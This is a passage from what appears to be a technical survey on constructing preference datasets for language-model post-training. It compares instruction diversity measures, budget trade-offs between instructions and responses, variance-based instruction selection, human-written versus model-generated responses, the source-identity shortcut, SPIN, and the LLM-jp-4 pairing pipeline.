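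These correlations probably overstate how useful the measures are for ordinary choices. Some of the datasets were only 100 distinct examples repeated many times. Others were random samples from Alpaca and Dolly, older SFT collections whose responses came from different sources, so response quality could explain part of their poor results. These datasets account for most of the spread in performance. Among established ways of selecting from the main pool, the combined benchmark score ranged only from 1.05 to 1.32, and random selection scored 1.20. Selecting with NovelSum scored 1.55. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, one of the two benchmarks, was 78.1%, compared with 75.5% for random selection.

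*Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) measures diversity with loss gradients instead of embeddings. The gradients show how training on an example would change a small proxy model, and two examples count as similar if they would change it in similar ways. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the gradient depends on the response as well as the instruction, so varied responses to repetitive instructions could also produce a high diversity score.

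### Topic and skill tags

One advantage of tags is that a developer can read them and see what a dataset is missing. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan et al., 2023) asked ChatGPT to name the intentions behind each instruction in a set of SFT datasets, without giving it a fixed list, and got more than 100,000 different tags. Dropping tags that appeared fewer than 20 times left 8,541, and merging spelling variants and near-synonyms left 6,587. The team also combined tags that almost always occurred together. They defined a dataset's diversity as the share of all tags that appear in it, and its complexity as the average number of tags per instruction.

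Dropping rare tags makes the list manageable, but coverage can then miss gaps in rare, high-stakes requests. If an unusual medical emergency appears only 15 times in the source data, its tag is dropped, and a dataset with no examples of it can still have 100% coverage. Coverage also gives all tags equal weight and counts a tag as covered after a single example.

To test diversity separately, Lu and colleagues built SFT datasets, each with 6,000 examples and about five tags per instruction, but covering different shares of the tags. Scores on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades, rose with coverage but were roughly flat between 50% and 90%. A random sample of the same size covered 71.9% of the tags and did about as well as a sample built to cover 70%, so random sampling from a broad pool gave most of the benefit.

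The team also built ten sets with full coverage but different complexity, averaging from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per instruction. All ten beat random samples, but those samples had both lower coverage and lower complexity, averaging about 4.5 tags. Among the ten sets, performance generally rose with complexity, though small increases made no clear difference.

Random selection has also been hard to beat in preference training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 instructions, with WildChat capped at 35%, was a strong baseline. Adding more programming instructions to this mix lowered the programming scores, so extra instructions in an area don't necessarily improve performance in it. More data did not steadily improve DPO either, and the team treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

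### More instructions or more responses

Judging responses costs money, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting more instructions and more responses to each one. Song and colleagues compared three ways to spend a budget of 48,000 judged responses. They trained two older open models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, with SFT, which imitates only the top-ranked response, and with preference ranking optimization (PRO), which also learns from the rest of the ranking. The scores below are average rewards from a separate reward model.

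| Method and model | 24,000 instructions, 2 responses | 16,000 instructions, 3 responses | 12,000 instructions, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, OPT-1.3B | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| SFT, OPT-1.3B | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| PRO, LLaMA-7B | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| SFT, LLaMA-7B | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Using fewer instructions with more responses each gave better results in every comparison. With LLaMA-7B, even 1,500 instructions with four responses each did slightly better than 24,000 with two each, for both training methods. GPT-4 also rated the outputs of LLaMA-7B models trained with more responses per instruction as better.

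Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the reverse for reward models in mathematics, where training on more questions consistently worked better for a given total number of solutions. They sampled up to 40 solutions to each of 11,000 questions, with each solution labelled correct or incorrect. This let them compare, for example, 5 solutions to every question with 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions, which is about 55,000 solutions either way. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 4 or 64 new solutions to problems from MATH, and the advantage of more questions was greater with 64.

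The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different numbers of responses per instruction. Song and colleagues compared two, three and four responses, while Hou and colleagues compared 5 to 40. Going from two responses to four could easily help more than doubling the number of instructions, even if going from 20 to 40 does not.

The benefit of more instructions also seems to depend on which type of model is being trained. In a separate experiment, Hou and colleagues used PPO to train language models, with 1 to 16 new responses per instruction. Most of the improvement came between one and four responses. Performance also rose quickly early in training and then levelled off, although more than 200,000 instructions were available. Additional instructions therefore helped language models little after a point, and less than they helped reward models in the same study.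 A plausible reason is that a reward model must learn to score responses to all kinds of instructions, while a language model already has most of the relevant abilities and needs fewer examples to start using them. However, the PPO experiment did not hold the budget fixed, because sampling more responses took more computation.

This experiment also makes it unlikely that the difference between chat and mathematics is the whole explanation. Extra responses improved PPO training on mathematics and programming, but performance on AlignBench, a test of general chat, fell when the number of responses reached 16.

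The way Song and colleagues obtained their extra responses probably favoured those responses too. HH-RLHF has two responses per instruction, so they generated the third and fourth with two other models, Curie and Alpaca. Longer rankings therefore included responses from more sources. One reward model ranked all the responses, replacing the human labels, and a larger model from the same project scored the results. With more candidates, the top response is more likely to be one that such reward models score highly.

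Much of the benefit of adding responses may have come from having a better one to imitate. SFT ignores the rejected responses, so it cannot learn from finer comparisons. Yet with 12,000 instructions, going from two responses per instruction to four improved SFT by 2.8 points for OPT-1.3B and 3.0 for LLaMA-7B, compared with 2.5 and 3.0 for PRO.

The budgets were also equal only in the number of responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so 12,000 such rankings contain 72,000 comparisons, while 24,000 rankings of two responses contain only 24,000 comparisons. If people judge one pair at a time, the design with four responses per instruction is considerably more expensive.

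### Newer evidence on the budget

Neither study used DPO, and newer experiments with it haven't settled the question. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a very small test on writing sonnets. DPO with one pair for each of 65 instructions improved slightly on SFT, by 0.28 points on a measure of text similarity. With 325 pairs from the same 65 instructions, it did not improve on SFT. The additional pairs differed only in their rejected responses, so they added no new preferred responses for the model to imitate. This fits the explanation above, but the differences are too small to prove much.

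For reward models, data quality can matter more than either number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to an initial dataset barely improved performance, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Djuhera and colleagues likewise got better results from UltraMix than from the larger TuluDPO.

Much recent research concerns reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, so most of the compute goes to generating responses. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) calculates the total number of responses by multiplying the instructions per update, the responses per instruction and the number of updates. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), the model first generates a few trial responses to each instruction to help choose which instructions to train on. With the total fixed at 12,288 responses per step, final accuracy was similar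 across different splits between trial and further responses, although the number of responses used for training varied by about a factor of two.

Other methods give some instructions more responses than others. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) reports that the number of attempts before a model first answers correctly varies greatly between questions, and proposes a way to divide a fixed number of attempts among them. The best division depends on which instructions the model can still learn from.

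### Which instructions carry a signal

An instruction teaches a model little if all the responses to it are equally good. For example, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning, scores several responses to the same instruction and subtracts the average score from each. If all the scores are the same, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

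The same happens if all the responses are equally bad, but generating more may then help. In *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026), questions that a model failed on all eight initial attempts received an average of 104 more attempts, of which 3.6 were correct. For a question the model always answers correctly, more attempts would probably produce only more correct answers.

DPO still updates the model when two responses are equally good, because each record names a winner. The judge's choice between them is nearly random, so the update moves the model toward whatever features the winner happened to have. Such records mostly add noise, along with any consistent bias in the judge's choices.

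Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, turned this idea into a way to select instructions. For an instruction x, they define:

PVar(x) = variance of p(x; yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here yᵢ and yⱼ are two responses sampled from the model, and p is the Bradley–Terry probability that yᵢ is better. Swapping the two responses turns p into 1 − p, so the average is always one half and the variance is at most 0.25. If all responses have the same score, as is roughly true for "Are you an AI assistant?", every p is 0.5 and PVar is zero. If a model instead refuses to explain how to hack a computer half the time, and refusals score 3 points higher than compliant answers, then half of all pairs contain one refusal and one compliant answer. In those pairs p is 0.95 or 0.05, and PVar is about 0.10.

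Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for an instruction is at most a constant times the cube root of PVar. The proof separates near-ties, which contribute little to the gradient, from the other pairs, which must be few when PVar is small. Because of the cube root, PVar has to be eight times smaller to halve the bound.

This theorem is a limited guide to choosing data, and the experiments are more informative. It only sets a maximum on the size of an update, so a high PVar allows a large update but doesn't guarantee one, and a large update may not be a good one. The basic version also uses the preferences implied by the model being trained. At the start of DPO these are all one half, which would make every gradient zero, yet DPO does learn from labelled pairs at that point. The version for practical use relies on a separate reward model and adds error terms for its disagreement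 with the model being trained.

In these experiments, the model generated five responses to each instruction, and a reward model scored them. Guo and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scored responses. They then trained the model on the half of the instructions with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The results below are win rates on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that compares a model with a fixed baseline and corrects for response length.

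| Model and instructions | Highest PVar | Random | Lowest PVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

High-PVar instructions did best each time, but the margin varied widely. Pairing the best response with the worst also gives these instructions larger quality gaps, which could explain their advantage. To check this, the team compared selecting instructions by PVar with selecting them by the largest reward gap. Selecting by PVar scored higher in all six tests, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. But in one of those tests, the lowest-PVar half scored 35.0% and the highest-PVar half 35.1%, so the effect isn't reliable.

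Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback's instructions with the highest PVar gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in this test as human, but UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4. They also don't report results for a random 10%, which might have done nearly as well, since DPO doesn't always improve with more data.

### When near-ties are useful

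Reward models may need almost the opposite data. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that the most useful pairs to label are those with a small difference in reward, because their winners are the hardest to predict. Another label helps to decide the winner when the estimated difference could be either positive or negative, but is unlikely to change the prediction when the difference is definitely positive and only its size is uncertain.

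The Bradley–Terry model supports this. If one response wins with probability p, the information that one verdict gives about the difference in scores is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 when one response wins 95% of the time. But a single verdict on a near-tie is nearly random, so a reward model has to combine evidence from many related pairs. Zhao and Jun also assume that no two responses are exactly tied. Their argument concerns which pairs to send to judges when training a reward model, and it doesn't imply that DPO will benefit from a near-tie with a single label.

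### The AIR experiments

Even for DPO, *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) appears to select instructions in the opposite way to Guo and colleagues. The study varied the labels, instructions and response pairs of a preference dataset one at a time. It generated responses with 17 open models, including the SFT model being trained, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score each response from 0 to 9. For each instruction, it calculated the variance of the scores of five responses from different models. Instructions with a variance of at most 1.5 gave better results than those with higher variance. Their results were also 2.2 points better on average than those from instructions that two models had rated as top quality.

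These results can be reconciled with those for PVar, because responses with low variance here can still differ in quality. Scores of 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have a variance below 1.5 and still allow a clear comparison between a 9 and a 7. Scores of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 have a high variance, largely because some models failed badly. A model that already avoids those failures learns little from seeing them rejected. Guo and colleagues sampled all the responses from the model they were training, so high variance meant that the model was inconsistent, which training can fix. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study tried the other's measure.

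The experiments on response pairs support comparing good responses that differ clearly. Pairs with a score gap of 2 or 3 worked best, beating those with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points on average and those with a gap of 4 or more by 5.4. Researchers disagree about how much the gap matters once the chosen response is good. He et al. found that absolute quality matters a great deal. Among pairs with similar gaps, those whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points.

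They also found that pairing a response from the model in training with one from another model helped, as long as either could be the chosen response. The model trained on this mixture averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the chosen response always came from the model in training, and to 15.9 when it always came from another model, below the model's score of 16.9 before DPO. He and colleagues suggest that if the source always predicts which response is chosen, the model can learn to recognize superficial signs of the source instead of quality.

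Finally, the team added their improvements one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Dataset | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data, labelled by comparing pairs | 40.37 | |
| Separate scores for each response | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Moderate gaps | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| High-scoring responses | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| One response from the model in training, one from another | 44.61 | 0.65 |
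| Low-variance instructions | 45.68 | 1.07 |

Selecting instructions contributed about a fifth of the total gain of 5.3 points. Its share might have been different if the team had added it first, because low-variance instructions with good responses overlap with what the earlier steps select. The model averaged 34.03 before DPO, and the ordinary preference data raised that by 6.3 points, more than all five refinements together.

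## Responses written by people

In most of the datasets described so far, models wrote the responses, because models write quickly and cheaply. Human-written responses enter preference pairs in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides that one response is better: a paid judge, a crowd of readers, the person who edited the response, or nobody.

### How human writing gets into a pair

Some preference datasets compare human responses with model responses without assuming that the human ones are better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts, whose writers had already added short summaries of their own. The team mixed these human summaries with summaries from various models and paid people to pick the better of two. About 28,000 of the nearly 65,000 comparisons, or 44%, included a human summary.

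*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a later OpenAI project, trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting its sources. Contractors wrote about 6,200 answers with the same search tools, and the model first learned to imitate these. The reward model then learned from pairs in which models wrote both answers. Human answers were used again only in the final evaluation, where they were compared with the model's.

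In other datasets, people wrote both responses. For SHP, Stanford researchers paired comments on the same Reddit post and marked the later one as preferred if it had the higher score. They did not use pairs where the earlier comment scored higher, because its score may only reflect the extra time it had to collect votes. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote replies and judged them, giving 461,000 quality ratings according to *awesome llm human preference datasets*, a list on GitHub.

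In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) made preference pairs without judging which response was better. Their method, SPIN, starts from an ordinary SFT dataset, which has one good response to each instruction. The model generates its own response to each instruction, and training treats the dataset's response as chosen and the model's as rejected. After each round, the improved model generates new rejected responses, while the chosen ones stay the same.

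People can also edit what a model wrote. Meta's annotators for Llama 3 could improve the response they preferred, so some records rank three responses, with the edited one on top. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection includes a separate set of model responses that people revised to follow written feedback.

### What human responses cost

Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract, with deliveries over about six weeks, costs around $500,000, but gives no separate price for written responses.

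Nakano and colleagues reported that a contractor needed about 15 minutes to write an answer and about 10 to compare two. At those rates, 100 hours of work produces 600 labelled pairs if models write both answers, 240 if a person writes one of them, and 150 if people write both. If the developer skips the comparison and marks the human answer as chosen, as in SPIN, 100 hours produces 400 pairs.

Comparing two answers took two thirds as long as writing one, partly because the contractors had to check whether the sources supported each claim. This suggests a smaller difference between judging and writing than is usually claimed, though the difference is probably much larger for short chat responses.

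None of these early projects tested whether the money would have been better spent on human-written responses. Stiennon and colleagues considered a fair baseline, SFT on human summaries that took as many hours to produce as their preference comparisons, but found it prohibitively expensive. Human-written responses do have one economic advantage, because a developer can reuse them by pairing them with outputs from each new model.

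### Why a developer might want them

Human-written responses can widen a dataset's coverage. If models write both responses in a pair, a judge can only choose between things that models already write. An experienced cook, or a lawyer who knows how a local court behaves, may know something that neither response contains. An expert can also correct a mistake that all the candidates share, whereas a judge choosing between two wrong answers can at most mark one as less wrong. Human-written responses also don't pass on another model's stock phrases or needless refusals, unless the writer pasted in a chatbot's answer.

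Some evidence suggests that skilled writers still have an advantage in specialized work. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) used a scripted negotiation from a company that makes communication training. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 90 similar scenarios and had it write an alternative to each of 23 scripted lines. Then 38 participants, who each saw about half of the conversation, chose the line that fitted best. The model's line got less than half of the votes at 20 of the 23 points, and its share ranged from 5% to 68%.

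When the same participants rated each line, the difference was less clear. Average ratings didn't differ significantly on five of six measures, including overall quality, and the model scored higher on the sixth, use of background knowledge. But the model's overall quality ratings fell relative to the human ones by about 0.03 points per turn on a five-point scale, or more than 0.6 points over the whole conversation.

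The design favoured the human lines, because the other speaker's lines came from the same script, whose writer had fitted them to the human version. Still, one would expect professionals to do well at training scripts. The two instructional designers the researchers interviewed wanted short replies that nudge the trainee towards the lesson without giving it away, and chat models don't usually write that way.

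### How human writing does against models

Ordinary writers on ordinary questions do less well. The table shows how often judges preferred a model's response to a human one.

| Study | Human responses | Model | Judge | Preferred the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users' summaries of their own posts | 13 billion parameters, SFT only | Paid people | 43% |
| | The same summaries | 1.3 billion parameters, RLHF | Paid people | 61% |
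| | The same summaries | 6.7 billion parameters, RLHF | Paid people | About 65%, corrected for length |
| Nakano and colleagues | Contractors' answers | GPT-3, best of 64 answers | Paid people | 56% |
| | Reddit's highest-voted answers | GPT-3, best of 64 answers | Paid people | 69% |
| Ashrafi and colleagues | Preferred comments in SHP | Hermes 3, 8 billion parameters, DPO | GPT-5.1 | 65.8% |
| | The same comments | The same model | A DeepSeek model | 79.1% |
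| | The same comments | The same model | A Llama model | 83.5% |

The only model that lost was trained only to imitate the human summaries. The others went beyond imitation, and selection explains much of their success. A WebGPT contractor wrote one answer in 15 minutes, while the model generated 64 and a reward model picked the best. People preferred that answer to the imitation-trained model's answer 68% of the time. Judging is easier than writing, and this matters even when it saves little time, because a judge (or a reward model trained on judges' choices) can pick out an answer that the contractors would seldom have written.

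Human responses also vary widely in quality, especially when the writers had another purpose. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave full marks to 23% of the Reddit users' summaries and to 45% of those from the larger RLHF model. For news articles, they preferred the article's first three sentences to the "highlights" that researchers had long used as model summaries. The opening sentences were longer, which explains much but not all of the difference. The team looked at 20 cases in which people had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because they were meant for readers who had already seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article.

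The comparison with Reddit answers has a similar weakness. Many questions on Explain Like I'm Five, the forum that WebGPT used, attract only a few low-effort answers. People also go there for simple, original explanations, but the judges had no instructions to reward those qualities. Nakano and colleagues therefore trust the 56% figure more than the 69% figure.

The newest results, from 2026, depend on model judges. Three judges compared responses from Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with the same human comments. Their results differed by up to 18 percentage points, so part of the preference for model text must come from the judge. The judge that favoured Hermes 3 most was a Llama model, and Hermes 3 is built on Llama. But all three preferred Hermes 3's responses, even though it is far from the strongest model available. A developer who collects forum comments today should therefore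 expect current models to answer most everyday questions better than the commenters, at least by the judges' standards.

### The source-identity shortcut

Suppose a developer has good human responses, marks all of them as chosen, and uses a model's responses as the rejected ones. An invented pair might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth? |
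| Chosen (person) | Freeze it, crack off what you can, then iron it through a paper towel. Teh towel soaks up the rest. |
| Rejected (model) | Great question! Removing wax is easy. 1. Soften the wax with hot water. 2. Scrub it firmly with a cloth. 3. Wash as usual. I hope this helps! |

The human response gives the better advice, since scrubbing pushes soft wax into the cloth. But it is shorter, has no numbered list or cheerful opening, and contains a typo. A model trained on this pair can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. Learning about length and lists also helps with nearly all the other pairs, while learning about wax helps with very few.

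Suppose the human response has better content in 70% of pairs across the dataset and is shorter in 95%. A reward model that used only content quality would predict 70% of the labels correctly, and its average loss could fall to about 0.61, from 0.69 for a model that guesses. A reward model that used only length would predict 95% correctly, and its loss could fall to about 0.20. Gradient descent will therefore strongly favour using length to predict the labels.

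Learning about length then interferes with learning about content, because in both reward modelling and DPO a pair has little effect on training once the model orders it confidently. When length alone has made the model 95% confident, the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 before the model has learned anything about wax.

The harm appears during RLHF, when the reward model scores responses that all come from one language model. It will still give the highest scores to the shortest, or perhaps to one with a typo. With DPO, the language model itself becomes terser and sloppier. He and colleagues suggested that the same kind of shortcut explained their poor results with pairs in which models wrote both responses but the source of each response revealed which one was preferred.

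High agreement between judges doesn't rule the problem out, because pairs with different sources are easier to judge but also make a shortcut available. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of comparisons between a human summary and one from an SFT model, but on only about 65% when both summaries came from the same RLHF model.

### What SPIN learns

SPIN builds this arrangement into its method, which makes it possible to work out exactly what it rewards. Its loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with λ in place of β and the previous round's model as the reference. Chen and colleagues show that the best possible model after one round is:

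π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · (p_data(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/λ)

Here p_data is the distribution of responses in the dataset. The ratio in brackets is large for responses that are likely in the dataset but unlikely from the old model, and its logarithm acts as the reward. The formula does not include quality, so the reward favors better responses only if the dataset's responses are better than the model's. Chen and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions and with a suitable λ, that training converges only when the model's distribution matches the dataset's, and they acknowledge that this limits the performance the method can reach.

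A single round can also overshoot. Suppose the old model uses bullet points in 60% of its responses, the dataset uses them in 20%, and the responses are otherwise alike. If λ is 1, the best new model uses them in exactly 20%. If λ is 0.1, a common value for β in DPO, it practically never uses them. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves toward it, so a habit that is merely less common among the human writers could disappear. Chen and colleagues suggest increasing λ as the model's responses approach those in the dataset, to keep training stable.

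SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 in four rounds. The model had already gone through SFT on UltraChat200k, and SPIN used 50,000 instructions from that same dataset. Further SFT on the full dataset added less than one point. After two rounds of SPIN, the model also outperformed one trained from the same starting point with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4.

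Chen and colleagues describe the chosen responses as human, but OpenAI's models generated them for UltraChat, so these results are not evidence about human writing. The experiments support the conclusion that a model can learn more from a fixed set of good responses by contrasting them with its own than by imitating them again.

One example shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has learned a useful lesson or a superficial one. Asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the original model made up precise percentages. The dataset's response began by admitting that it had no current data. After one round of training, the model made nearly the same admission and gave no percentages. It may have learned not to invent figures, or only a typical opening that happens to lead away from them, and the loss is the same in both cases.

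### Ways to reduce the shortcut

Having a person edit a model's response removes many of the differences between human-written and model-generated responses. If the person corrects only the scrubbing step in the model's response about wax, both versions keep the list, the greeting and most of the wording, so the correction is the main difference left to learn.

However, edits can have their own patterns. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries, then tested which version other people chose and which the reward model scored higher.

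| Effect of the edit on length | People preferred the edit | The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% |

These averages imply that about three quarters of the edits made the summary longer. If a developer marked every edit as chosen, a model could predict most of the labels by picking the longer version. A second person also did not prefer the edited version in about one case in seven, so an independent judge is still useful for edited pairs. Stiennon and colleagues used these pairs only to test the reward model, which already scored longer summaries too highly.

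A developer can also match the style of the two responses. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human summary had 24 to 48 tokens, and asked their models for summaries within the same limits. Nakano and colleagues removed all citations from the model's answers before comparing them with Reddit's, but still thought that the difference in style could reveal the source. This was less of a problem when they compared the model's answers with their contractors', because the model had learned its style from the contractors' answers.

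The most direct remedy is to balance the pairs that mix human and model responses, so that each source is preferred equally often. If judges prefer the human response in 700 of 1,000 such pairs, the developer can keep the 300 pairs that the model won and a random 300 of the others. The source then no longer predicts the label, but the developer loses 400 pairs. Adding pairs in which both responses come from models, or both from people, also helps, because the source can't distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. Stiennon and colleagues' dataset had some of this protection, though not by design, because more than half of its comparisons contained no human summary.

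An easy check is to measure how well a trivial rule, such as always preferring the shorter response, predicts the labels. If the rule does almost as well as the trained reward model, the model may have learned little beyond that rule.

### Training on human and model responses

Finding out whether human-written or model-generated responses make better training data requires training on both, not just comparing their quality, because a weaker response may still teach a model something new. In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025) did this for conversations with people in distress. In every version, the rejected responses came from the Llama model they were training. The chosen ones came from people, from GPT-4, or from the same Llama model after it had reflected on the user's situation and revised its first attempt. They trained each version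 in two rounds.

| Chosen responses | Overlap with human replies, round 1 | Round 2 | Variety of word pairs, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.29 | | 72.83 | |
| Human | 14.93 | 16.99 | 93.71 | 92.75 |
| GPT-4 | 16.37 | 17.40 | 93.45 | 84.12 |
| The model's own revisions | 15.22 | 16.69 | 95.67 | 82.96 |

The overlap score, BLEU-2, counts words and word pairs that a response shares with a human reply to the same conversation. The GPT-4 version scored higher than the human version in both rounds, even though the replies used for comparison came from ESConv, the dataset that also supplied the human chosen responses. Human responses kept the model's wording more varied in the second round.

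The instructions, their number and the source of the responses all changed together, so this comparison doesn't establish that GPT-4's responses are better for training. The human responses answered conversations from ESConv, which has about 1,300, while GPT-4's came from two synthetic datasets with nearly 15,000 in total. The scores are also a poor measure of emotional support, as Ye and colleagues point out, and people evaluated only their main method, not these three versions.

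The source shortcut could explain some of the improvement. The original model was wordy, while ESConv's supporters wrote replies of about 22 words, so learning only to be brief would probably increase the model's overlap with those replies.

A clean test would change only who wrote the chosen responses and keep the instructions and rejected responses the same. None of these studies does that. SPIN's experiments had no human responses, the role-play study involved no preference training, and OpenAI's summarization project trained on both human and model responses without separating their effects. Ye and colleagues could have come close by having GPT-4 reply to the ESConv conversations at the same length as the human replies.

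## Responses generated by language models

When models write both responses in a pair, developers must decide which models to use, how many responses to collect, and how to choose the preferred one. These decisions affect both quality and the tendencies the trained model can learn from the models that wrote its data.

### Four recipes

In the simplest method, the developer samples several responses to the same instruction from one model. The responses differ because the model generates each token partly at random, and some are better than others. A judge scores them, and the developer pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.

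Another approach collects responses from many models. For UltraFeedback (2023), four models drawn from a pool of 17 responded to each of about 64,000 instructions, and GPT-4 scored the responses. Nectar, from the same year, contains GPT-4's rankings of seven responses to each of about 183,000 instructions. A ranking of seven contains 21 pairs, so Nectar provides about 3.8 million comparisons. Tülu 3 (2024), the project behind TuluDPO, applied much the same method as UltraFeedback to 271,000 instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

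A developer can also create preference pairs without a judge. In delta learning, for example, a large model writes every chosen response and a small model from the same family writes every rejected one. This requires only two responses per instruction, but some labels will be wrong because the small model sometimes gives the better response.

The last recipe weakens the instruction instead of the model. Lambert gives the example of asking for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter "g". The developer sends a model the full request, then sends it again without the rule about the letter. The developer then stores both poems as responses to the full request, which makes the second poem the worse response. If the same model writes both, they should differ mainly in whether they follow the rule, and a program can check that.

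### Who decides the winner

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sort common preference datasets into three types. (DCRM is their measure of how much of the difference between two responses is useful.)

- Same source, judged: one model writes both responses, and a reward model or another judge picks the winner.
- Different sources, judged: two models or two people write the responses, and a judge picks the winner. UltraFeedback is an example.
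- Different sources, fixed: the response from the source believed to be stronger always wins. SPIN and delta learning work this way.

The altered-instruction recipe usually falls into a fourth combination that they leave out, with one source and a winner fixed in advance.

To compare the three types, Huang and Goyal took 60,000 instructions from UltraFeedback and trained several small models with DPO. For the same-source data, they sampled five responses to each instruction and paired the highest-reward response with the lowest. For the other two types, they took one response from a Gemma model and one from a Mistral model. The results below are win rates on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

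| Responses to each instruction | Winner decided by | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Five from the model being trained | Reward model | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Five from Gemma | Reward model | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Five from Mistral | Reward model | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| The same Gemma and Mistral responses | Gemma always wins | 13.3% | 10.3% |

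The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use identical responses. Their labels differ only in the roughly 30% of pairs where the reward model preferred Mistral's response. Always choosing Gemma's response left six of the eight scores that Huang and Goyal report for these two models below their starting values.

Always marking the same model's response as chosen adds labels that the reward model considers wrong. It also makes the source a perfect predictor of the label, so the trained model can learn the same shortcut as when every human response is marked as chosen. Huang and Goyal found signs of this shortcut. For instance, Gemma's responses contained more emojis, and so did those of the trained models. They also had GPT-4o-mini name the main differences between each model's responses before and after training. For Llama 2, 29% of the differences were improvements in relevant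 qualities such as helpfulness when the reward model's labels were used, compared with only 19% when Gemma's response was always chosen.

The advantage of using a single source is less certain because the single-source pairs contain the best of five responses, while the mixed pairs were chosen from only one response per model. He et al. also found that mixing sources helped, as long as the preferred response could come from either source.

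### Best against worst in LLM-jp-4

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a recent pipeline of the same-source type, for a family of open Japanese models. It has six steps:

1. Take instructions mostly at random from the SFT data, and add a set about safety.
2. Sample four responses to each from the SFT model at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's own token probabilities unchanged.
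3. Have gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 for safety.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. If several tie for lowest, use up to two of them, each in its own pair.
5. Keep a helpfulness pair only if the best score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2. For safety, the best score must be above 3 and the gap at least 1.
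6. Discard pairs in which one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

Scores of 9, 7, 5 and 5 would give two pairs, both with the response scored 9 as the chosen one. Scores of 8, 8, 8 and 7 would give no pairs because the gap is too small. Scores of 6, 4, 3 and 2 would also give none because the best response isn't good enough.

Each of the two LLM-jp-4 models has a dataset built from its own responses, with 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Filtering also changes the mix of instructions. One mathematics source provided 5,000 pairs for the smaller model at low reasoning effort and 5,000 at medium, but only 874 at high effort. A likely reason is that with more reasoning, all four responses to a problem were usually correct, which left no difference in quality to learn from.

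The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had already written most of the reasoning and answers that these models imitated in SFT, and had selected which examples to keep. Any consistent bias in its preferences therefore enters the training more than once. Liu and colleagues don't compare the models before and after DPO, so their results don't show how much the preference pairs contributed.

### Three kinds of pair in Olmo 3

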